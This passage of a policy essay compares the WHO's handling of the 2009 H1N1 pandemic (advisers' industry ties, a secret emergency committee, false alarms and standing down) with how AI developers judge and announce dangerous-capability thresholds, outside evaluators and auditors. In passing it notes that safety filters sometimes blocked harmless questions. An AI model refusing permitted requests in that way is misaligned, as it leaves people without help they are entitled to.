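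Three scientists who wrote parts of the guidance had financial ties to both Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made rival antiviral drugs. Fred Hayden wrote the part on antivirals while Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy. GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of zanamivir, had paid him until 2002. Arnold Monto, who wrote about vaccines, had consultancy fees and research support from both companies. Karl Nicholson, who wrote a general account of pandemic influenza, had accepted fees and travel money from both, though he said his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001.

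The scientists had declared these ties elsewhere, including in medical journals, and all three told the journalists that the WHO required declaration forms from people at its meetings. But the WHO published the guidance without any statement of interests. When Cohen and Carter asked to see the forms, Margaret Chan's office refused. Under the WHO's own 2003 rules, people with a conflict of interest should in some cases stay out of the work it affected. Without the forms, nobody outside the organisation could tell whether it had followed those rules.

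A declaration in a journal was a poor substitute. Steven Miles, a bioethicist quoted in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), pointed out that many journals charge for access. A health official in Thailand or Nepal might have the WHO's guidance but not the article in which its author had declared a payment. (At the end of their own article, the *BMJ* disclosed that the WHO had paid Cohen's expenses for two conference talks. It took one sentence.)

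The WHO conceded the point within a week. CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010) reports that the WHO had reviewed the forms in 2002 but regretted the "oversight" of not publishing a summary, and admitted that it published such summaries inconsistently.

Similarly, the WHO did not mention in its 1999 pandemic plan that drug manufacturers provided all the funding for the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza, which helped prepare the plan. The group also lobbied politicians, and in its policy plan for 2006 to 2010 it urged governments to develop a policy for stockpiling antivirals. In Butler's article *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, the group's chair, Albert Osterhaus, defended the group, saying that it kept a "clear firewall" between itself and its funders and listed them on its website.

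### Did the payments shape the guidance?

Hayden advised countries considering antiviral drugs that they "will need to stockpile in advance" because supplies were very limited. Many governments did, and by June 2010, according to Cohen and Carter, billions of dollars' worth of oseltamivir and zanamivir lay unused in warehouses.

The case for a stockpile depended on whether the drugs prevented serious illness, and the evidence for that was thin. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess oseltamivir for the European Medicines Agency, told the journalists that its effects were "clear but not very impressive". The trials had not shown that it prevented serious complications. A Roche-sponsored study, with Hayden among its main authors, reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by 60 percent, but the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, later could not verify that figure. This is the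 investigation's most troubling finding, because Roche was paying the author of the advice and had also funded some of the research behind it.

Still, the payments do not show that Hayden would have written anything different without them. Michael Osterholm told Butler that 22 scientists and officials had contributed to the 2004 document, and that it was "naive" to think three of them could control its recommendations. Everyone involved was worried about H5N1. A vaccine would take months to make, so it was natural to want a drug that governments could stockpile.

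An American example in the journalists' own article shows how officials can favour a drug for reasons other than money. In 1999, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir. They thought it worked no better than a placebo for patients who were also taking remedies such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician on the case, believed the managers would "feel better if there was something on the market" if a pandemic came. This is one former employee's view of his managers' motives, but the WHO's advisers could easily have reasoned in the same way.

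Experts can also share a bias that a declaration form would not reveal. People who have spent their careers studying influenza are likely to think it important, whether or not a company pays them. In 1978, after an earlier swine flu scare, Harvey Fineberg, who later led the Review Committee, wrote that expert panels tend towards "group think" and over-selling, and gave "the influenza fraternity" as an example. Flynn quoted the passage with approval.

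A fair test would be to give the same evidence to a second panel without industry ties and compare the two panels' advice. Nobody did this in 2004, so influence on the guidance remains possible, but the journalists did not establish it. When a critic accused them of insinuating it, they replied that this was "the researcher's reading into it, not necessarily ours".

### The secret committee

The WHO named the members of its standing vaccine advisory group and published summaries of their interests. It did neither for the Emergency Committee, which advised Chan on the pandemic. Only the chair, John Mackenzie, was publicly known.

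The WHO explained that it withheld the experts' names because companies or governments might put pressure on them, since the SARS epidemic had shown how much economic damage a health emergency could do. It usually named advisers once their work was finished. Most advisory groups meet once, sometimes for a single day, so the public does not wait long, but the Emergency Committee worked from April 2009 to August 2010.

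The secrecy harmed people it was not meant to affect. David Salisbury, who chaired the vaccine group, said that because his members' names were public, people assumed they had given the advice on pandemic levels. Journalists subjected them to "unfair personal abuse" over decisions they had not made.

Anonymity did not keep all pressure away either. Governments could not lobby committee members whose names they did not know, but at the World Health Assembly in May 2009 they pleaded with the WHO to delay Phase 6, and Mackenzie heard their pleas. When the Review Committee later asked members about anonymity, five respondents wanted names disclosed and four, including Mackenzie, did not. He had worked with the WHO during SARS and remembered pressure from drug companies, diagnostic test makers and governments.

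The WHO published the names of its Emergency Committee's members when it ended the pandemic alert in August 2010. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists the interests declared by five of the 15 members and one adviser.

| Person | Declared interest | Personal or institutional |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Monto | Consultancies for GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each worth less than $10,000; a Sanofi Pasteur grant for a vaccine trial in 2007–08 | Personal, except the grant |
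| Nancy Cox | Support from the drug manufacturers' international federation for work on influenza vaccines and viruses | Institutional (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) |
| John Wood | Contract research for the federation and four companies | Institutional (a British standards laboratory) |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work for vaccine makers including Sanofi, Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline | Institutional (UK Health Protection Agency) |
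| Claude Thibeault | Medical consultant to the International Air Transport Association | Personal |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Consultancies for Roche, Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline that ended in 2007, worth less than $7,000 that year | Personal |

Monto was the only member who had declared personal payments from drug companies. Cohen and Carter found that GlaxoSmithKline had paid him $3,000 in speaking fees during the last three quarters of 2009, when the committee was active. Cox, Wood and Zambon worked for public laboratories that need contact with manufacturers, for example to develop and check vaccines. Thibeault's clients were airlines, which lose money when people are afraid to travel. If this interest had any effect, it would have favoured a lower alert.

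The WHO had judged that none of these interests justified excluding anyone, and had told the other members about them. That judgement is defensible for most of the list. Monto's case is less clear, since he was advising on an alert that could increase sales for several companies that had paid him. But the WHO had not published a standard for when a tie was serious enough to exclude someone, so readers could not check its judgement.

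Suspicion continued after the WHO released the list. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies* (2010) reported that "a further four experts" had received industry support. These were presumably Cox, Wood, Zambon and Ferguson, three of whom had declared only money paid to their institutions. If the WHO had published the same list in April 2009, it would probably have caused a minor argument about Monto. In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *As WHO Swine Flu advisors are revealed, PACE rapporteur renews call* (2010), Flynn welcomed the list but insisted that the public should know "from the outset" who recommends an alert.

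### Did industry influence the declaration?

Flynn's case rested largely on motive. He cited a JP Morgan estimate that vaccine makers would earn $7 billion to $10 billion from H1N1 vaccine in 2009. Some governments paid two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine, and he described companies pressing them to activate contracts quickly on a "first come – first served" basis. His complaints about how the companies sold vaccine are reasonable, but they do not show that anyone influenced the WHO. Flynn seems to have known this. After presenting his report alongside the *BMJ*'s editor, he wrote on his blog that they had "just avoided saying it was the Pharmas that did it".

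Cohen and Carter asked whether companies had supporters on the secret committee who had pushed for a pandemic declaration, since the declaration "triggered the contracts". Butler showed that in many countries it did not. Britain, France, Canada and several others had placed large orders weeks before the declaration on 11 June 2009. On 22 May, the United States ordered $649 million of vaccine antigen (the part that provokes immunity) and $283 million of adjuvant, which strengthens the response. Cohen and Carter conceded the point.

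Butler went too far, though, in concluding that the committee could not have influenced these orders "in any way". It had already advised Chan to declare an international emergency in April, and its officers had agreed to Phase 5. Governments that ordered in May were reacting to an alarm the committee had helped raise. Some other countries also had sleeping contracts that did depend on the pandemic declaration. The timing of the orders weakens the journalists' theory but does not disprove it.

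The timing of Phase 6 is better evidence. A company hoping the declaration would increase its sales would have wanted it as early as possible, but the WHO waited for weeks while outbreaks grew outside the Americas. The Review Committee, in its report, treated this delay as a direct answer to the charge that the WHO had rushed. The only outside pressure on record came from governments that wanted the WHO to wait.

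The Review Committee interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives, and read the organisation's internal papers. It found no sign that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, the advice the WHO received or the decisions it made, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of this. It believed that critics who inferred a hidden commercial motive had overlooked the ordinary wish of public health officials to prevent disease.

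This finding is strong evidence against a deliberate plot, which would probably have left some trace in documents or interviews. It is weaker evidence against unconscious bias, because people seldom notice that a consulting fee has made them more sympathetic to a company. The committee that reached the finding was also not entirely separate from the people it was judging. According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of its 29 members came from the same roster of experts from which the WHO chose its emergency advisers. Still, drug companies' money is very unlikely to have changed the date of the declaration, because any bias would have had to overcome a written condition, an advisory committee in which most members declared no interests, and pleas for delay from several governments.

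In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Chan wrote that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decision-making. She could speak only for her own motives, since she could not know what had influenced each of her advisers.

By then the WHO had let the suspicion grow for almost a year. The accusation that it was hurrying to Phase 6 for the industry's benefit appeared in the media in July 2009. The WHO did not reply until 3 December, when it called the criticism "understandable but unfounded" in *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009). The Review Committee thought the WHO had made its denials of the false charges less believable by refusing to admit its real faults over disclosure.

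### What the WHO changed

Chan promised stricter rules on dealing with industry, although she did not specify them in her letter, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions* (2010). In the same week, the WHO promised to routinely publish summaries of advisers' interests and to review whether to name the members of future emergency committees sooner.

The Review Committee recommended that the WHO publish each proposed member's name, background and relevant ties at the time of appointment. The member would then serve a probationary period during which the public could comment. The WHO would also set clear standards for disqualifying people, say when it could make exceptions to obtain rare expertise, and appoint an ethics officer. The members' discussions would stay confidential. The Review Committee reasoned that if the advice is private, the public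 has a stronger claim to know how the advisers were chosen.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe wanted to go further. Its *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) called for excluding everyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive decisions. It also suggested a public fund for independent research and advice, which drug companies might be required to finance.

Governments later amended the treaty to require some disclosure. Under the amended Article 49, the Director-General must share an emergency committee's membership and the evidence for declaring or ending an emergency with all countries bound by the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. This would have answered governments' questions in 2009, but Flynn had wanted a broader duty to inform the public.

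### When the developer holds every role

An AI developer may set the threshold, run the test, judge and announce the result, and then earn money from the model. Nobody at the WHO in 2009 had a comparable conflict of interest.

Disclosing AI developers' conflict of interest would achieve little, because the public already knows that Anthropic profits from Claude and OpenAI from its GPT models, but often cannot see the evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2009, by contrast, people could read the condition for Phase 6 and follow the case counts, but could not find out who was paying the WHO's advisers.

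Some interests inside a company are less visible. Staff who assess a model may hold shares or stock options in the company, which could be worth far more than the consultancies that Monto declared. A safety team's budget and standing may also depend on executives who want to release the model. A company could disclose whether the people who made the final judgement had such interests without revealing anything about the model.

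### Incentives in both directions

The more obvious temptation is to find that a model has not crossed a threshold. Crossing one can require expensive security and filters that annoy customers, and can delay the model's release while competitors release their own. Where a law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, crossing a threshold can also create legal duties.

Conflicts of interest make close results hard to trust. Anthropic's figures for its biological weapons trial and its research acceleration, for example, were both 1.97, just short of a mark of 2. Both figures may be honest, but someone had to choose how to score the trial and which research to count, and small choices like these can move a result across the mark. Readers would worry less if the people making those choices had no stake in the result.

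Developers can also gain by announcing danger. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is advertising the model's capabilities, which may attract investors and customers. The announcement may also help persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that the company's rivals would find harder to meet. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would not hurt a company that keeps its weights private, but it could destroy the business of a competitor that gives its models away.

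This suspicion deserves less weight when a company loses something by acting on its own warning. OpenAI slowed work on Astra when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and Anthropic paused general releases in November. Both lost time against close competitors, which makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as marketing. A warning that leads to no delay and no new safeguards deserves more scepticism. The effect of regulation also depends on the specific law. California's SB 53, for example, puts its main duties on the largest companies, not on their smaller rivals.

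Developers have incentives both to understate danger and to exaggerate it, so an outsider cannot correct for these incentives by assuming that developers always do one or the other. Outsiders had the same difficulty in 2009 with a committee whose members had ties to both vaccine makers and airlines.

### Outsiders with access

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting an outside organisation check its judgement. In October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

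METR soon reported the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration of the company's research. METR's work may not have prompted Anthropic to declare its research threshold met that November, but it shows that an evaluator with good access can publicly contradict a developer while the question is still open. The Review Committee could publicly contradict the WHO only after the pandemic had ended.

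METR's finding should also be interpreted with a care that critics of the WHO did not always take. An understatement that suits a company does not prove that the company meant to mislead. Anthropic may have measured acceleration badly, or the pace may have changed while it was writing the report. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The bank comparison is imperfect here too, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

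OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because if an assessor finds a problem a week before a release and publishes a month after it, customers will already be using the model.

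METR now works inside both companies, which resembles a problem Cohen and Carter saw in influenza, where the WHO, the drug industry and public health agencies all relied on the same small pool of experts. An evaluator that depends on access may hesitate to offend the company that grants it, or may come to share that company's assumptions. It may also gain attention and funding from alarming results. These risks are a reason to have more than one competent evaluator, not to distrust METR in particular, whose report on Anthropic was plainly not written to please.

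The White House has also asked for auditors. On 3 December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are set. An auditor that a company hires and can replace also has a reason to go easy on it, a familiar weakness in financial auditing. The commitments are voluntary, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline or ignored its auditor.

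### The lawsuit over slowing down

Chatbot subscribers have raised the opposite worry, that developers are too willing to agree on caution. On 18 September 2026 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

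Under competition law, an agreement between rivals to produce less is suspect because customers may then pay more for a worse product. A joint pause could fit that description even if every company believed it was preventing a catastrophe. However, public statements that happen to match fall far short of an agreement, and allegations in a lawsuit still have to be proven.

The suit could still affect how companies design thresholds. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on what its competitors can do and how safe their models are, so applying those promises well requires information that competitors may be afraid to exchange. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber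 of Commerce in November, most of the competition lawyers and other experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for any discussion of safety could also protect companies that wanted to keep out a cheaper rival. The risk is smaller if a public body writes the shared threshold and each company decides separately how to meet it. Evaluators could also share conclusions, such as whether a competitor's safeguards meet the standard, without revealing the competitor's plans or prices.

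### Design question: which roles must be separated, and what must be disclosed at the time?

Under the strictest option, the developer would only build the model, and a public body would write the thresholds, run the tests and announce the results. Fineberg's view of expert advice supports some separation of these roles. He told Cohen and Carter that disclosing a conflict of interest may be enough for a journal article, but that for people whose judgement influences policy "revealing is not enough".

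It is difficult to exclude people with conflicts of interest without losing expertise. Nicholson argued that companies, or people with ties to them, held some of the most relevant knowledge about influenza drugs, and Osterholm said that excluding such people would "exclude the universe of expertise". The objection is stronger for AI, because a developer's staff know best how to get a model to perform at its full ability. A wholly independent tester with less skill or computing power might report that a dangerous model was safe.

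Barbara Mintzes, a drug policy specialist, suggested to the journalists the compromise of consulting experts who work with industry but keeping them off the committee that decides. Similarly, an AI developer could run most of the tests and explain them, while people with no stake in the release decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Those people would need to be able to repeat some tests and order others, or the developer could still influence their decision by choosing what to show them.

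Judging the result is the first role that should be separated from the developer. A conflict of interest in writing the threshold matters less if the developer must fix the wording before testing begins, and one in running the test matters less if someone else can repeat it. But if the company that profits from the release also makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough, every close result will look suspect.

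Deciding who should pay the evaluators is harder. The European parliamentarians' idea of a fund financed by industry could work for AI if all large developers paid into it and an independent body assigned the evaluators. A government could assign them instead, but if it wants its own companies to lead the field, it also has an interest in reassuring results.

The information made public on the day of the decision should include who made the judgement, what financial ties they have to the developer, whether any of them disagreed, and what kinds of evidence the developer withheld and why. The outside judges should also be free to publish just their verdict on whether the threshold was crossed, not crossed or uncertain. A developer may have good reason to redact the evidence, but the verdict alone would seldom help a rival or a criminal.

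Mackenzie's worry about pressure justifies keeping the discussions private, and perhaps the names of junior staff who might face harassment, but not the interests of the people who decide. The WHO at least promised to name its advisers when the pandemic was over. Developers assess one model after another, so if they promised to disclose everything once the work was finished, they might never have to keep that promise.

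## False alarms, standing down and lost credibility

Even an independent judge will sometimes raise an alert over a danger that does not arrive. Some of these false alarms result from errors, such as a laboratory mixing up two samples or a tester scoring a failed task as a success. Others are reasonable precautions, because the evidence pointed to a real chance of serious harm.

Outsiders often can't tell a sound precaution from an overreaction, particularly when the precaution works, because nobody sees the damage it prevented. In June 2026, Wellington in New Zealand declared a local emergency and hundreds of people evacuated because forecasters expected very large waves. The waves came, and one buoy measured a maximum of about 10 metres, but they did little damage and people asked whether officials had overreacted. The forecast had been right, according to Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026),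 in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*. Flooding also depended on the tide, the shape of the coast and small changes in the storm, which models capture imperfectly.

The H1N1 alert was accurate about spread, but it looked like a false alarm to people who had expected mass death.

### When a small chance justifies acting

Suppose a harm would cost L if it came, and the probability that it will come is p. A response costs C and averts a share e of the loss. Without the response, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C for certain and still expect to lose p(1 − e)L. Responding is cheaper when

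C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or more simply, p × e × L > C.

Responding to an alert is worth the cost when the probability of a real emergency, p, is above C ÷ (e × L), where C is the cost of responding, L is the loss an emergency would cause without a response, and e is the fraction of that loss the response prevents. If L is 100, e is 0.8 and C is 5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25 percent. About 94 percent of alerts issued exactly at that threshold will be false alarms, but responding to them all breaks even on average, because sixteen responses cost 80 and the one that meets a real emergency prevents a loss of 80.

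Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, made a similar calculation for Aesop's shepherd boy, assuming that a response saves the whole flock. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour lose $60, and a wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

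Fewer than 94 percent of alerts would be false, because most would be issued at probabilities above the 6.25 percent threshold. If forecasts of every probability were equally common, 47 percent of alerts would be false. For rare dangers, most estimates are low, so the share would be closer to 94 percent.

The threshold also depends on the response. If telling a government agency about a dangerous model carries a burden of 0.5 on the same scale and is just as effective, it is worth doing once the probability reaches 0.6 percent. A long halt with a burden of 40 is worth doing only once the probability reaches 50 percent. A single trigger for both will be too late for telling the agency or too early for the halt.

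### What one positive test shows

A good test can still produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. If 5 percent of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, a test with 90 percent sensitivity would catch 45 of those 50 models. If the test also has 90 percent specificity, it would wrongly flag 95 of the 950 harmless models. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32 percent, would be dangerous.

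By the rule above, the developer should still act on all 140 results, because 32 percent is far above 6.25 percent. It can leave the 860 cleared models alone, since only five of them, or 0.6 percent, are dangerous.

A second test helps more with standing down than with the first decision. If another test of the same quality also flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 81 percent. If the second test clears the model, the probability falls to 5 percent, just below the threshold, and the developer could lift the safeguards. These figures assume that the two tests make independent errors. If both tests fail to get the model's best performance, they will tend to be wrong together, and the second will add little information.

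### Counting the warnings people will ignore

A false alarm may also make people less willing to respond next time. This future loss, F, arises only if the harm does not come, so the rule becomes p × e × L > C + (1 − p)F, and the threshold for p rises to (C + F) ÷ (e × L + F).

The table uses the same figures as before. It assumes that another equally serious emergency will come while people still remember the false alarm.

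| People who ignore the next real alert because of this false alarm | F | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.25% |
| One in ten | 8 | 14.8% |
| One in four | 20 | 25% |
| Half | 40 | 37.5% |

The threshold is very sensitive to F, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure. An official who believes warning fatigue is strong will wait for a probability several times higher than an official who does not. Missing a real emergency also damages trust. If F is 20 and the loss of trust from a missed emergency is also 20, counting that loss lowers the threshold from 25 to 21 percent.

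Roulston and Smith modelled the effect differently, by assuming that compliance with all warnings rises as the forecaster raises the threshold. In one case, protection cost only 1 percent of the possible loss and people were mildly intolerant of false alarms. The best threshold was then about 30 percent instead of 1 percent, which cut total costs by more than half. By their formula, compliance would be about 40 percent at the lower threshold and 79 percent at the higher one.

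Their result for rarer dangers is more relevant to AI. When confident forecasts are very rare and people respond only to near-certain ones, raising the threshold saves less than 5 percent, because the forecaster gains compliance with warnings it hardly ever issues. So a developer worried about a rare catastrophe can't solve the problem of lost trust just by staying quiet until it is sure.

### Do people stop listening?

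Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on the effects of false alarms, because about three quarters of US warnings are false and the rate varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

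That is a large effect, but casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a severe storm, what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, yet they did not seem to know that false alarms were common there. Nearly two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People may respond to experience without keeping count, or these counties may differ in some other way that affects sheltering.

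Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached the opposite conclusion from four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people protected themselves, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. They concluded that fears of complacency "may be overblown". But their surveys were poorly suited to finding an effect, because the average share of false alarms was about 87 percent, and for some 30 percent of the respondents it was 100 percent. Responses from people who have known only unreliable warnings can't show how others would react to reliable ones.

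Results from experiments and opinion surveys are also mixed. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought weather warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants received advice from a computer and decided whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice, but a very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions.

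People can tire of warnings even when the danger is real. Air-raid alerts in Ukraine prevented as many as 45 percent of casualties in the first months of the war but became less effective over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

Repeated false alarms probably reduce compliance, by an amount that varies a great deal between hazards. A single false alarm usually does not if people understand why it happened, according to Mackie's *Warnings Briefing Note* (2023). This matters for AI because developers can explain an alert much more easily than they can make their tests perfect.

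### The pandemic that did not come in 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found a swine influenza virus, similar to the one from 1918, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 people there. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, proposed vaccinating the whole American population, and President Gerald Ford agreed. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, on a budget of $137 million.

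The pandemic never came, but doctors found more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, than expected among vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would be roughly 450 in all. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

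Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who worked with him on the programme, still thought the government had been right to put protection first. Sencer's original memo had argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. This is the decision rule with a very large L. It is a reasonable argument for buying vaccine but a weaker one for injecting everyone, because injections can harm healthy people.

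Califano asked Neustadt and Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), argues in its closing chapter, *Reflections*, that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to begin mass vaccination. Manufacturers needed an answer on making it within two weeks, because they were about to slaughter the roosters used to produce fertilised eggs for the vaccine. Nobody had to decide about mass vaccination so soon. The government could have had the vaccine made and then waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

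Sencer and Millar reply that influenza might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. The programme's pace gives this argument some support. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed about 44 weeks to reach 200 million. Some state officials claimed that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months if the virus had reappeared. People would certainly have been more willing to queue with an epidemic in the news, but a fivefold increase in speed was a lot to expect.

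Refusing to state a probability did more damage than deciding to prepare. Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, considered it unscientific to put a number on the risk and were proud of refusing to do so. Ford therefore had only a "strong possibility" to go on, with no figure to revise as months passed without a new case. As long as his advisers told him that a pandemic remained possible, he had no grounds for changing course.

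The health authorities lost credibility, and the false alarm was only part of the reason. The manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which suggested to the public that something was wrong with it. Three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and the press covered the deaths heavily, although investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused them. Neither account measures how many Americans refused a later vaccine because of what happened in 1976.

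### Trust after 2009

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned that the WHO's lack of openness would reduce confidence in public health advice, which could be disastrous if the next pandemic was much worse.

French surveys soon gave it some support. In a regular national health survey, the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from less than 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010, and was still about a quarter in the mid-2010s. Seasonal flu vaccination among French people at higher risk fell from about 60 percent in winter 2009–10 to about 52 percent a year later.

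The United States received the same WHO alert, yet its seasonal vaccination rate rose slightly over the same period, from about 41 to 43 percent of the population, so a false alarm alone can't explain the fall in France. France had bought far more vaccine than it could use and then publicly cancelled much of the order, and its government's handling of this is a likelier cause. In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported that children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy after receiving one of the pandemic vaccines. Any later loss of trust there may be a response to a real injury that better wording of the alert would not have prevented.

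### Did the backlash slow later declarations?

After H1N1, the WHO did not declare another international emergency until May 2014, over polio. It then declared one over Ebola in West Africa, but only after the disease had been spreading for months. Some critics thought the WHO held back because it had been accused of raising a false alarm over H1N1, which would be a natural reaction.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. The Review Committee suspected that the cause was instead the work and expense of the first declaration. In internal messages about Ebola that the Associated Press published in 2015, WHO officials worried about offending the affected countries and harming their economies. Worries of this kind existed before 2009. The polio declaration also counts against a general reluctance, since WHO made it when countries had reported fewer than a hundred cases that year.

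Any effect the backlash had did not last. In 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox against the advice of most of his advisers, and in 2026 he declared one over Ebola before his committee had met. By then, inquiries had also criticised the WHO for acting late. An official who remembers only the last inquiry will tend to make the opposite mistake to the one it criticised, which is a good reason to examine alerts followed by little harm and missed emergencies by the same standard.

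### Ending the alert in August 2010

On 10 August 2010, Chan announced that the world had moved into the post-pandemic period and ended the PHEIC. Out-of-season outbreaks had stopped, H1N1 was circulating alongside other influenza viruses, and in some places 20 to 40 percent of people had been infected and had some immunity. She expected H1N1 to keep circulating as a seasonal virus. She said "pure good luck" had helped the world, because the virus had not become more lethal.

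The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained in June that the WHO had not quickly revised its position, despite "overwhelming evidence" that it had vastly overestimated the seriousness of the pandemic. The Assembly confused the pandemic phase, which did not depend on severity, with the WHO's severity rating, which had been "moderate" from the first day.

The charge is fairer if it concerns how the WHO lowered its alert level. The 2009 guidance provided for a post-peak period once influenza had fallen below its peak in most countries with adequate surveillance. This had happened in much of the northern hemisphere by the end of 2009. In February 2010 the Emergency Committee advised that it was too early to conclude that all parts of the world had passed their peak, because it was concerned about new spread in West Africa and the coming winter in the southern hemisphere. These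 were sensible reasons for caution, but "all parts of the world" is a stricter test than "most countries". In the end the WHO skipped the post-peak period.

The WHO would have been embarrassed if it had stood down and a second wave had followed, while waiting did it little harm. The delay was more difficult for governments, which were trying to cancel vaccine orders and explain themselves to voters while the top alert remained in force. The WHO could have made this easier by publishing a new severity assessment every month or two, even if the phase stayed the same.

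### GPT-2 and the first AI false alarm

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy.

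Many researchers dismissed OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as publicity, and people still bring it up when a developer calls a new model dangerous. OpenAI's choice is defensible under the decision rule. Delaying the release of a research model by nine months did little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. But the delay may have prevented little misuse, given how soon others could copy the model.

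OpenAI handled part of the stand-down well. It promised at the start to discuss its approach publicly again in six months, and it released the model in stages, which gave it a chance to look for misuse before each larger release. But it did not say how likely it thought the harm was, or what evidence would have made it withhold the full model permanently. Critics could therefore treat the uneventful release as proof that the warning had been foolish, even though it was equally consistent with a sensible precaution against, say, a 5 percent risk.

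### Reactions to announced thresholds

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made at least six announcements that a model or their research had reached a threshold, or that they could no longer rule it out. The early ones changed little outside the companies, apart from filters that sometimes blocked harmless questions. The 2026 announcements had larger consequences for the companies' own work, but some people suspected they were advertising.

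It is too early to say whether these alerts have caused fatigue. Like tornado warnings, they are frequent and usually followed by no visible harm. But people find out within an hour or so whether a tornado has come. If nobody uses a model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, no one may have tried, or the model may never have had the ability. The audience therefore has no clear result by which to judge whether the developer's warnings are reliable.

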